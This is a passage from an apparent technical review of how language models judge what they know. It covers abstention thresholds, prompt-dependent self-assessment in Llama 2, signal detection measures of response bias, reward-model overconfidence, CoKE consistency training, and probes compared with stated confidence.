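A model that uses its confidence to decide when to abstain can still abstain on the wrong questions. GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time when it had to answer every question, and 69.1% of the time on the questions it chose to answer when allowed to abstain. If its answers had otherwise stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

### Task, wording or model?

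The papers partly measure different things. Kumaran and colleagues mainly tested whether a model declines the questions it is less sure about, while RiskEval and Moon tested whether it declines more questions when the threshold rises. A model that always abstained below 77% confidence would pass the first test and fail the second. But GPT-4o did respond to the threshold, so the different measures don't fully explain the different results.

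Several features of the GPT-4o prompt could account for it, and other experiments allow a rough test of each:

- The prompt offered abstention as a named option. Moon's extra line did too, and the threshold still had almost no effect.
- The thresholds covered the whole scale. RiskEval's covered nearly as much of it, from 9% to 99%, and abstention stayed flat.
- The model had to consult its confidence before deciding. A similar instruction made no difference in RiskEval.

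None of these is enough alone, but they might work together. Asking for expert advice may also be more attractive than giving up, which would fit the strong effect of rewards in I-CALM. But Moon's rule also rewarded abstention, by up to 0.9 points at the highest threshold in the table, and the small models did not abstain more as that reward grew. None of these experiments compares asking for help with saying "I don't know" with all else equal.

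The choice of model probably explains more. Moon gave the final versions of the four small models 200 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA, using the same rule as Kalai and colleagues. None abstained detectably more at a threshold of 90% than at 75%, whereas the four leading models had abstained more as the threshold rose. The questions and wording were very similar in both tests, so they are less likely to explain the difference.

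Ability can't be the only factor, since RiskEval found little response in fairly recent models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Its questions required harder reasoning, and its rule penalised errors without rewarding abstention. The difference in the rule may not matter much, because Kalai and colleagues found in a small check that stating penalties worked about as well as stating rewards.

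Wording affects how often models abstain, and it can hide the threshold's effect. If the researchers had tested Gemma 3 27B with only their first prompt, they would have concluded that the threshold had no significant effect on it. So when a model's abstention rate doesn't change with the threshold under a single prompt, that is weak evidence that the model can't follow thresholds. A high abstention rate is equally weak evidence that the model does follow them, since an instruction can raise the rate just by naming the reply to use for abstaining.

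### Taking the decision away from the model

A developer can have a program compare a confidence score with the threshold, rather than rely on the model to follow an instruction to abstain. Moon tried this with P(True), after using questions with known answers to convert it into an estimated probability of being right. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" prompt on the same 500 questions, averaged over the 12 versions.

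| Threshold | Answered: prompt / program | Right among answers: prompt / program |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% |
| 75% | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% |
| 90% | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% |

Raising the threshold can never make the program answer more questions. At 50% it clearly scored higher than the prompt, mostly because it answered more questions. At 75% the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 90% neither did much better than never answering. The result also depended on a good conversion. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions of PopQA, the program answered 29% of them at the 75% threshold and scored below a model that always abstains.

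Training the model to follow thresholds had mixed results. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, labelled according to its converted P(True). The model then answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold but 17% at the 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, it went back to answering 93% of the questions.

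## Why the prompts disagree and lean towards one answer

In Ren and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT declined many questions in advance and then judged its answers to them correct. In 2024, Chen and colleagues made a fuller comparison by testing four kinds of prompt on the same questions with two models, Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B. Both models date from 2023 and are obsolete, so the figures are of historical interest, but they show how much a single model's judgments of what it knows can differ between prompts.

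### Four prompts on two Llama 2 models

Each model received 2,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. A question counted as known if the model's plain answer exactly matched the answer key. The 7B model's answers matched on 45.2% of the TriviaQA questions, 16.6% of Natural Questions and 21.7% of PopQA. The 13B model's answers matched on 52.0%, 21.9% and 23.5%, respectively.

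The models then judged themselves under each prompt, with wordings like those shown earlier for the panda question. Stated confidence needs a cut-off before it can count as a claim to know, and Chen and colleagues searched for the best one on TriviaQA training questions with known answers. These are the results on TriviaQA, in per cent:

| Prompt | 7B: known questions answered or claimed | 7B: unknown ones admitted | 13B: known questions answered or claimed | 13B: unknown ones admitted |
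|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior self-assessment | 96.3 | 7.5 | 88.6 | 14.2 |
| Posterior self-assessment | 70.5 | 57.9 | 100 | 0.3 |
| In-context abstention examples | 86.4 | 25.8 | 99.7 | 1.5 |
| Stated confidence with a fitted cut-off | 14.3 | 95.8 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

When the two groups of questions are weighted by size, the 7B model's self-assessment before answering was "Yes" for about 94% of all questions, while its stated confidence passed the cut-off for about 9%. The two results therefore conflicted on at least 85% of the questions. The larger model could answer more of the questions, but its self-assessment after answering was useless because it gave "Sure" for nearly every question.

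The other two question sets changed the picture again. Each cell gives known questions answered or claimed, then unknown ones admitted:

| Prompt | 7B, Natural Questions | 7B, PopQA | 13B, Natural Questions | 13B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior self-assessment | 97.0 / 10.3 | 65.4 / 31.8 | 81.3 / 26.5 | 38.2 / 81.8 |
| Posterior self-assessment | 62.7 / 55.6 | 31.6 / 82.8 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.1 |
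| In-context abstention examples | 53.6 / 65.1 | 42.3 / 85.3 | 96.8 / 6.7 | 90.8 / 25.1 |
| Stated confidence with a fitted cut-off | 17.5 / 95.0 | 17.6 / 97.3 | 44.7 / 89.8 | 50.8 / 81.8 |

When asked in advance whether it knew the answer, the 13B model replied "Yes" for 86% of the TriviaQA questions it couldn't answer but only 18% of the PopQA ones. The 7B model did worse than chance on PopQA, replying "Yes" for 68.2% of the questions it couldn't answer and 65.4% of those it could. The direction of the lean therefore depends on the combination of prompt, model and questions. Only stated confidence leaned the same way in all six cases, towards marking questions as unknown.

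### Separating the leaning from the information

If a prompt draws "Yes" 94% of the time, the answers might still contain information about what the model knows. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception under uncertainty, can separate the model's bias towards "Yes" from its ability to tell known questions from unknown ones. It assumes that every question gives the model some evidence that it knows the answer, and that the model claims to know whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Known questions give more evidence on average than unknown ones. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it measures discrimination. The criterion $c$ is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages, and it measures response bias.

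Let $H$ be the share of known questions the model claims to know (the hit rate) and $F$ the share of unknown questions it claims to know (the false-alarm rate). The standard formulas, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to language models, are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of the normal distribution, as $\Phi^{-1}$ did for meta-d′. A negative $c$ means a leaning towards claiming knowledge.

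For posterior self-assessment by the 7B model on TriviaQA, $H$ is 0.705 and $F$ is 1 − 0.579 = 0.421. Then $z(H)$ is 0.54 and $z(F)$ is −0.20, which gives $d'$ = 0.74 and $c$ = −0.17. For stated confidence, $H$ is 0.143 and $F$ is 0.042. Then $z(H)$ is −1.07 and $z(F)$ is −1.73, which gives $d'$ = 0.66 and $c$ = 1.40.

| 7B model, TriviaQA | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
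| Prior self-assessment | 0.963 | 0.925 | 0.35 | −1.61 |
| Posterior self-assessment | 0.705 | 0.421 | 0.74 | −0.17 |
| Stated confidence | 0.143 | 0.042 | 0.66 | +1.40 |

On these figures, posterior self-assessment and stated confidence were about equally informative but leaned in opposite directions. The gap of 0.08 between their sensitivities is smaller than the sampling error. Their $S_{\text{aware}}$ scores still differed, at 64.2 and 55.1, because a lopsided cut-off lowers that average. With a neutral cut-off, a sensitivity of $d'$ would give an average of $\Phi(d'/2)$, or about 64 for posterior self-assessment and 63 for stated confidence. For the 13B model's stated confidence, $d'$ = 0.75 and $c$ = 0.12. Its average was nine points above the smaller model's, and most of that difference seems to come from a better-placed cut-off.

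This result rests on several assumptions, and one of them is doubtful. The formulas require the evidence to have a normal distribution with the same spread for known and unknown questions. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with the token probability of each answer as the evidence. In all 42 conditions the spread was wider for right answers. If $s$ is the spread for unknown questions divided by the spread for known ones, sensitivity becomes

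$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;\big(z(H) - s\,z(F)\big)$$

For the two chat models in that study, $s$ was mostly between 0.5 and 0.65. With $s$ = 0.6, the sensitivity of the 7B Llama's posterior self-assessment is 0.80, close to the earlier figure, but the sensitivity of its stated confidence drops to −0.04, so its stated confidence is uninformative. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curves when the cut-off is far from the middle.

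Token probability differs from stated confidence, so 0.6 may be the wrong value here. But Chen and colleagues' search for the best cut-off also counts against the equal-spread assumption. If the stated confidences had a sensitivity of 0.66 and varied smoothly, some cut-off would have produced an average near 63 on TriviaQA, and the search should have found it. Perhaps the confidences clustered on so few values that no cut-off near the middle existed. The sensitivity of posterior self-assessment is therefore fairly certain, but that of stated confidence could be anywhere from about zero to 0.66.

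The +1.40 is also partly a result of the researchers choosing the cut-off afterwards. The model output a number, and the researchers used the fitted cut-off to convert it into a refusal.

The formulas don't suit some other cells of the tables. The 13B model's posterior self-assessment rejected about three of its 960 wrong answers and none of its right ones, and three rejections are too few to estimate sensitivity. The formulas fit the results for in-context examples only loosely, because a wrong answer to a known question lowers the first score even though the model didn't abstain.

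Comparing $c$ across question sets can also mislead. Dong and colleagues point out that, on an ordinary benchmark, the criterion is relative to that benchmark's mix of examples. For the 7B model's posterior self-assessment, $c$ rises from −0.17 on TriviaQA to +0.71 on PopQA. The model may have become stricter, or its cut-off may have stayed the same while the evidence was weaker for both known and unknown questions, since PopQA has many obscure subjects.

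### Wording and reply options

A model may lean towards one answer because of a preference for a particular word. Chen and colleagues tried one wording of each prompt, always naming "Yes" before "No" and "Sure" before "Unsure", so their results can't show whether a model leaned towards the claim, the word or the position.

Dong and colleagues designed a test that can distinguish a model's preference for a word from its threshold on the evidence. The 1,880 questions are about actions, for example whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. A rule computes the right answer and the strength of the evidence on a scale from −3 to 3. A model's criterion is the point on this scale where it becomes as likely to reply "Yes" as "No". Of the 21 models with a reliable estimate, 18 replied "Yes" less often than the rule warranted.

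The researchers then reversed the question, asking for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" now meant acting. If a model has a real threshold $\tau_d$ and a preference $b$ for the word "No", its criterion is $\tau_d + b$ under the normal wording and $\tau_d - b$ under the reversed one. Half the sum of the two criteria gives the threshold, and half the difference gives the preference. In a hypothetical case with criteria of 3.8 and −3.0, the threshold is 0.4 and the preference is 3.4, so nearly all of the apparent caution comes from the preference for "No".

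Four of the 16 models in this test were like that, three of them from the Qwen3.5 family. The other twelve stayed reluctant to act even after the correction. Two releases of Mistral Small had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10 although both have 24 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine the leaning. The leaning wasn't a fixed trait of a model either, since it didn't predict the same model's leaning on three of four other benchmarks. The same method would suit self-assessment before answering, with "Do you know the answer?" paired with "Is the answer unknown to you?"

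In an older and larger test of opposite wordings, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) put almost 38,000 question variations about legal texts to five models. It concluded that in English they lean towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement, but its counts suggest otherwise. A consistent model would reply "no" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half of its replies would be "no" whatever its opinions. GPT-4o replied "no" 51% of the time, and the other four models between 35% and 40%.

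All five models rejected the statement more often under both wordings than when they chose between two neutral labels. This doesn't show in Braun's comparison because he compares the "no" replies to "Do you disagree?", which accept the statement, with the neutral replies that rejected it. Some models may also have misread the double negative. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Current models still lean strongly towards one answer, but which answer varies by model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models, including recent reasoning models, strongly favour "yes" and others "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) covers ten frontier models and 1.35 million replies to moral dilemmas. It found that the bias was widespread but took different forms in different models, and that the largest apparent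 biases came almost entirely from the surface form of the question. In *Represented but misread* (2026), where models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, the two-way answers also often depended on which option came first.

### Agreement and self-flattery

Another explanation is that models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. A model can agree with "Are you sure that the answer is China?" by saying "Sure", but "Is the answer China or India?" gives it no single answer to agree with.

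Many questionnaires can test for this because they contain reversed items, where agreeing indicates less of a trait rather than more. If a model's replies reflected a stable trait, both kinds of item would give the same profile. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared the two kinds in 56 models and attributed most of the apparent consistency to response bias. The result hardly changed when the researchers left out reversed items containing a negation, so difficulty with words like "not" doesn't explain it.

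A model may also favour itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they, and an unnamed AI agent, would behave in certain ways. On six evaluations of harmful behaviour, they predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for the agent when the question described the behaviour in general terms. On a test of capability, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. The predictions about the agent were at least as accurate, so naming the model in the question changed the level of the prediction without adding information, which is a response bias. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is exploratory.

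Both tendencies could explain why the 13B Llama was "Sure" of everything and why both Llamas claimed in advance to know the answers to so many TriviaQA questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models trust an answer more when it appears in their own turn, which would add to the effect. But none of this explains why the 7B model, given the same posterior prompt, was "Unsure" of most of its PopQA answers.

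### Training rewards for sounding sure

Post-training could make a model lean towards one answer if it rewards confident replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards come from a second model, the reward model, which is trained on pairs of replies where people preferred one to the other. If people tend to like confident replies, or if confident replies tend to be better in the training data, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for confidence itself.

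Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of replies from a standard benchmark and appended random confidence scores, 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. When two replies differed only in the score, the reward models consistently rated the confident version higher, even if people had rejected that reply. The researchers also found that, on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, models stated mostly high confidence after this kind of training, while the earlier versions used more of the scale.

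The link between biased rewards and poor calibration is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. For Llama 3 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons. Much of this reduction came from higher accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4% while the error fell from 0.208 to 0.173. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was already about 93% before training and rose only to about 94%, so training on these rewards had little room to raise it.

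Leng and colleagues offer two remedies. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. If $\hat{r}$ is the score of a reply without its confidence statement, $\Delta r$ a running average of such scores and $s$ the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the new reward is

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \Delta r)(s - 0.5)$$

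Under the revised reward rule, high confidence raises the reward for an above-average reply and lowers it for a below-average one. With this rule, the calibration error of Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA fell to 0.046. The change lowered the model's inflated confidence but left it just as poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.584, compared with 0.582 after ordinary training and 0.589 before any reinforcement learning.

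Rewards probably contribute to overconfidence in stated figures, but they are a poor explanation for the whole pattern in the Llama 2 results. Both models went through similar post-training but leaned in different directions under the same prompts.

### Changing the words, and changing the answer

If wording causes so much of the lean towards one answer, we might expect stated confidence to jump whenever the prompt changes. This is hard to test because, as Kim and Kang note, studies that change the prompt usually also change the answer that the model rates.

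Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, avoided the problem by comparing only answers with the same meaning. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Stated confidence was very steady, with a standard deviation across the versions that averaged about one percentage point on SciQ and two on PopQA.

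The researchers then kept the prompt fixed and sampled ten answers to each question. A useful confidence figure should change when the answer changes, since two different answers to a factual question are rarely both right. They measured how much more the figures differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For stated confidence, the difference was only three points larger on SciQ and seven on PopQA. P(True) did better, with 18 and 25 points. Stated confidence seems to be steady largely because it hardly depends on the answer.

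A high AUROC does not rule out this failure. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, an artificial confidence figure that depended only on each question's difficulty, not on the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.83. Such a figure could help a user decide which questions to put to the model, but not which of two answers to the same question to trust.

Larger changes in wording can have larger effects, though not in every model. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asked models for probabilities on four prediction tasks and then told them that squared error would decide their score. The probabilities typically changed by 0.07 to 0.11 for two GPT settings and DeepSeek, about as much as they varied from one run to the next. For Llama, they typically changed by 0.22, more than twice the variation between runs.

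Small models also stay overconfident when the prompt is reworded. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small chat models on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. The models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and every model was still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. Results were mixed on four easier tests, so the models were not overconfident by a fixed amount. One paraphrase of the task caused a different failure in Mistral 7B, which gave a machine-readable confidence figure in only 0.2% of its replies on a sentiment test.

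Some of the lean towards one answer may not depend on the prompt's exact wording. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence in Qwen2.5 3B to particular internal components. Across three rewordings of the confidence question, six to eight of the ten most important components stayed the same.

The timing of the question can matter more than its phrasing. The later experiment closest to Chen and colleagues' comparison involves questions about images. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, asked three models whether they were certain, either in the same message as the question or in a second one after the answer. These are the shares of all answers that were wrong although Qwen2.5-VL was certain of them:

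| Question set | Asked with the answer | Asked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dyn-VQA | 13.5% | 67.1% |
| Visual7W | 32.6% | 43.2% |
| MMMU Pro | 37.6% | 36.9% |

When the second message began with "I don't think your answer is right", another model, LLaVA, rejected every answer it had given. On Dyn-VQA this raised the share of its verdicts that matched the key from 25% to 90%, because about 90% of its answers were wrong. The 13B Llama did the opposite and was "Sure" every time.

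### Training the prompts to agree

A developer who has some questions with known answers can shift a model's leaning fairly easily. Dong and colleagues shifted four models' criteria by training each to imitate a copy of itself whose internal activity they had pushed towards "Yes". Sensitivity did not change significantly, and accuracy rose by one to five points. Training on the right answers instead raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, because it improved sensitivity too. On benchmarks with a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score worked as well as pushing internal activity in 19 of 20 cases, and choosing the constant took only 50 labelled examples.

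Correcting each prompt's leaning separately would still leave the prompts free to disagree on individual questions. Chen and colleagues' training method, CoKE, addresses that disagreement. It has two stages and needs no answer key:

1. The model answers questions from the TriviaQA training set. The lowest token probability in each answer serves as its confidence. The bottom 10% of questions become "unknown" examples and the top 20% "known" ones, about 23,000 in all.
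2. The model trains on three prompts for every question: a prior one, a plain request for the answer, and a posterior one. It learns to keep its answer to the "known" questions and admit ignorance on the others.

The training loss, the quantity that training reduces, has two parts. One rewards the right kind of reply to each prompt. The other penalises disagreement between the three:

$$L = L_{\text{unsup}} + L_{\text{con}}, \qquad L_{\text{con}} = \sum_{1 \le i,j \le 3} \lVert P(y_i \mid x_i) - P(y_j \mid x_j) \rVert^2$$

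Here $x_i$ is one of the three prompts and $y_i$ is the reply with the same meaning in that prompt's format. Suppose that for an unknown question the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "No" before answering, 0.8 to "Unknown" when asked for the answer, and 0.3 to "Unsure" after answering. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.25. The sum counts each pair twice, so the penalty is 1.24. If all three probabilities were equal, the penalty would be zero. A model could also reach zero by claiming to know everything, so the penalty only makes sense together with the first part of the loss.

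The next table shows results for the 7B model. Consistency is the share of questions on which the prompts lead to the same verdict.

| | TriviaQA: consistency / $S_{\text{aware}}$ | Natural Questions: consistency / $S_{\text{aware}}$ | PopQA: consistency / $S_{\text{aware}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.4 / 50.0 | 45.6 / 50.0 | 17.7 / 50.0 |
| CoKE without the penalty | 42.0 / 75.6 | 45.0 / 69.2 | 60.6 / 74.8 |
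| CoKE | 85.0 / 75.0 | 83.5 / 70.1 | 87.6 / 77.0 |

The original model's consistency comes almost entirely from its leanings. It always answered when asked plainly, so all three verdicts could agree only where it also replied "Yes" and "Sure". According to the earlier tables, it was "Sure" of about 55% of its answers on TriviaQA, 47% on Natural Questions and 20% on PopQA, and its consistency is just below those limits. The trained model, when asked plainly, claimed to know roughly half of the TriviaQA questions. Three unrelated verdicts with that split would agree about a quarter of the time, so its 85.0% consistency reflects real agreement.

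Without the penalty, the model became much better at recognising what it knew, but its verdicts on TriviaQA agreed less often than before. Adding the penalty doubled consistency on TriviaQA and changed $S_{\text{aware}}$ by less than a point. On PopQA, which was not used in training, the penalty raised $S_{\text{aware}}$ by 2.2 points. Making the prompts agree is thus separate from making them accurate, and most of the accuracy came from the "known" and "unknown" labels. On TriviaQA, the trained model's hit and false-alarm rates give a sensitivity of about 1.35, compared with 0.74 for the best original prompt in the earlier calculation, and show almost no leaning towards one answer.

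Chen and colleagues also compared CoKE with ordinary fine-tuning that uses an answer key to choose which questions to mark as unknown. The answer-key method did better on TriviaQA, averaging 79.4 and 82.0 for the two models against CoKE's 75.0 and 73.3. On the two question sets that neither method had trained on, CoKE was ahead by about three to four points in three of the four comparisons and level in the other.

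Similar training works on newer models in at least one other task. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reliability via Explicit Knowledge Boundary Modeling*, had Llama 3 8B extract details such as a hotel's price range from conversations and mark each one "sure" or "unsure". On one dataset, 86% of the details marked "sure" were right when the prompt only described the labels, compared with 94% after fine-tuning on labels that reflected the model's own successes and errors. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figure rose from 83% to 94%. The model reads these details in a conversation rather than recalling them, so the result provides little evidence about stored facts.

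CoKE's labels leave out the middle 70% of questions, where the model is neither very confident nor very unconfident. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM*, argue that two labels can't describe this group. A right answer with a low token probability may turn out wrong on the next attempt, so they add a third label for partial knowledge. The score behind their labels equals the token probability $p$ for a right answer and $1-p$ for a wrong one, so, oddly, a wrong answer with a probability of 10% scores as high as a right one with 90%.

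The labels at the top of CoKE's scale have a more serious weakness. If the model has learned a falsehood and repeats it with a high token probability, CoKE labels the question "known". Training then teaches the model to give three consistent responses: "Yes" before answering, the false answer, and "Sure" afterwards.

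## Signals inside the model compared with what it says

CoKE took its training labels from token probability, without asking the Llama models how sure they were, and the trained models became much better at recognising what they knew. Token probability evidently held information that the models' replies to the prompts left out. So a prompt can fail because the model has no information about whether its answer is right, or because it has some that its reply leaves out.

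Researchers try to tell these cases apart by comparing a model's stated confidence with other signals from the same model on the same questions. If another signal separates right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does, the model has information about whether its answers are right that its replies don't convey.

### Three other signals

Token probability comes from the answer itself. One common version is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $m$ tokens:

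$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} P(a_i \mid \text{the text before } a_i)\right)^{1/m}$$

A model's confidence in an answer can be scored from the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40%, their product is 36% and the score is its square root, 60%. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low just because they have more tokens. The score takes almost no extra computation, but the developer has to release the probabilities. It also depends on wording, because a model that could answer either "the USA" or "the United States" splits the probability between them, which lowers the score of each.

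Measuring agreement among repeated answers needs no such access. Researchers ask the same question several times with some randomness switched on and count how often the answers match. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning. If group $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of the answers, the entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is 0 when all answers agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. *Read Your Own Mind*, a 2025 paper on confidence in reasoning models, describes semantic entropy as comparatively well calibrated. But generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and the entropy is also 0 when a model repeats the same mistake every time.

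A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{right} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ on questions where they already know whether the model was right. The language model itself doesn't change. Probes therefore need both open access to the model and an answer key, while stated confidence, as Wang and colleagues point out, comes in the same reply as the answer.

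Cacioli compared several signals on the 1,000 TriviaQA questions for which Gemma 3 4B almost always stated maximum confidence.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Spread of probabilities for the first token | 0.701 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.805 |
| Probe at the best of six positions | 0.837 |
| Number of right answers among ten samples | 0.999 |

The last figure counts right answers, although Cacioli presents it as a score for agreement. Calculating it requires an answer key, which a user with a new question doesn't have. A true agreement score would rate a repeated wrong answer as highly as a repeated right one. The other rows do support the view that this small model contains information that is missing from its output.

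### Token probability against stated confidence

In an early comparison, token probability performed much better than stated confidence. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, had four models answer Natural Questions and add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. They also converted token probability into a binary judgment, using a cut-off fitted on a fifth of the questions. All four models are now obsolete. The last three columns below are calculated from the published shares, and $d'$ measures discrimination, as in the analysis of the Llama 2 prompts.

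| Model | Stated verdict matches key | Token verdict matches key | Always "uncertain" | $d'$, stated | $d'$, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.1% | 72.5% | 70.4% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 51.8% | 65.5% | 59.8% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT | 52.5% | 67.4% | 57.7% | 0.51 | 0.84 |

Most of the internal signals' lead over stated confidence comes from the cut-off. The models said "certain" far too often, while the fitted cut-off marked most answers as uncertain, and most answers were wrong. On the two open models, the cut-off did barely better than marking every answer "uncertain". When $d'$ is used to remove the bias toward either verdict, only ChatGPT's token probability looks clearly more informative than its stated confidence, although $d'$ is a rough guide when cut-offs favour one verdict so heavily.

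Token probability and stated confidence carry partly different information. Their rank correlation on Natural Questions was only 0.22 to 0.37, so many answers with a high token probability came with an "uncertain", and many with a low token probability came with high stated confidence.

Which signal performs better also depends on the text that precedes the answer when researchers measure its token probability. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only that text. In the bare version, the model saw the question followed by "Answer:". In the other, it saw the full prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. They compared the two versions across five open models and four datasets, for a total of 20 combinations.

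| Signal, mean of 20 combinations | Mean level | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the full prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | not given | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The token score's average calibration error is the same in both rows because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. The score was usually too low after the bare question and always too high after the full prompt, so which version was better calibrated depended on the model's accuracy. Within a combination, the calibration gap between the token score and stated confidence changed by an average of 0.287 between the two versions, almost as much as the gap's average size with the bare question (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations, which of the two signals was better calibrated also changed.

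The full prompt improved the token score's discrimination in all 20 combinations. On average, the token score went from clearly worse than stated confidence to slightly better. Most of the change came from the instruction. Telling the model to give a short guess, with no mention of confidence, was enough to put the token score ahead by 0.019. A chat model given a bare question probably tends to open with a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability whether or not it is right.

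The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the model replies with a single letter and the ranking never switched. For ordinary questions, a claim that token probability is "better" or "worse" than stated confidence means little without the exact prompt. Kim and Kang recommend reading the token score in the prompt that produced the answer when deciding whether to give that answer. A cut-off fitted in one prompt can't be reused in another, because changing the prompt raises the average score for identical answers from 15% to 73%.

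### What probes recover

Probes beat stated confidence more consistently. In *Future Confidence Distillation*, Kale tested five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, fitting linear probes at every eighth layer. The probes read the model's activity at the end of a prompt asking for its confidence, either before or after it answered. The table shows the difference between the best probe's results and those of the confidence the model stated at the same point.

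| Questions | ECE, before answering | ECE, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | −0.18 | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Maths | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Logic | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.09 | +0.15 |

On factual questions, calibration error fell by nearly half when probes replaced prompts. But the probes had the advantage of training on labelled answers. Each could learn how often the model is right from more than a thousand examples, since 60% of the 1,800 questions per domain were for training. Researchers could also use the same labels to correct the model's stated confidence, and such corrections alone have cut calibration error by more than half in some tests. The AUROC gain of 0.10 to 0.11 is stronger evidence of unreported information, because a correction that keeps the order of the answers can't produce it.

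Kale also trained a second probe to predict, from the model's activity before the answer, the probability the first probe would give after it. If $t_i$ is the first probe's probability and $\hat{c}_i$ is the second's, training minimises $\sum_i (\hat{c}_i - t_i)^2$. The second probe recovered much of the improvement in calibration without the model having to generate an answer. A target such as 0.6 gives the second probe more information than a label of "right" or "wrong".

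Probes don't always do much better when the model answers first. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, trained small neural networks on 1,000 questions each model had answered correctly and 1,000 it had got wrong. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, their results convert to an $S_{\text{aware}}$ of 61 before the answer and 65 after. They also turned each question into multiple-choice versions, using answers the model had generated, and lowered the confidence if the probe's prediction changed between versions. This improved recognition of unknown questions by 5.6% on Natural Questions.

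Information that a probe finds inside a model may also be available from the model's output scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" reached 0.89. The model scored "YES" higher than "NO" for every question, but generally by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid.

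Moving the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four solved examples to the prompt raised it to 82%, mainly by moving the model's scores towards the cut-off rather than reordering them. The failure in this task was largely response bias, as with many of the prompts that get the same reply to every question.

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to sort failures into three kinds:

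- The scores for the possible replies rank the cases well, but all lie on one side of the cut-off. A better cut-off repairs this.
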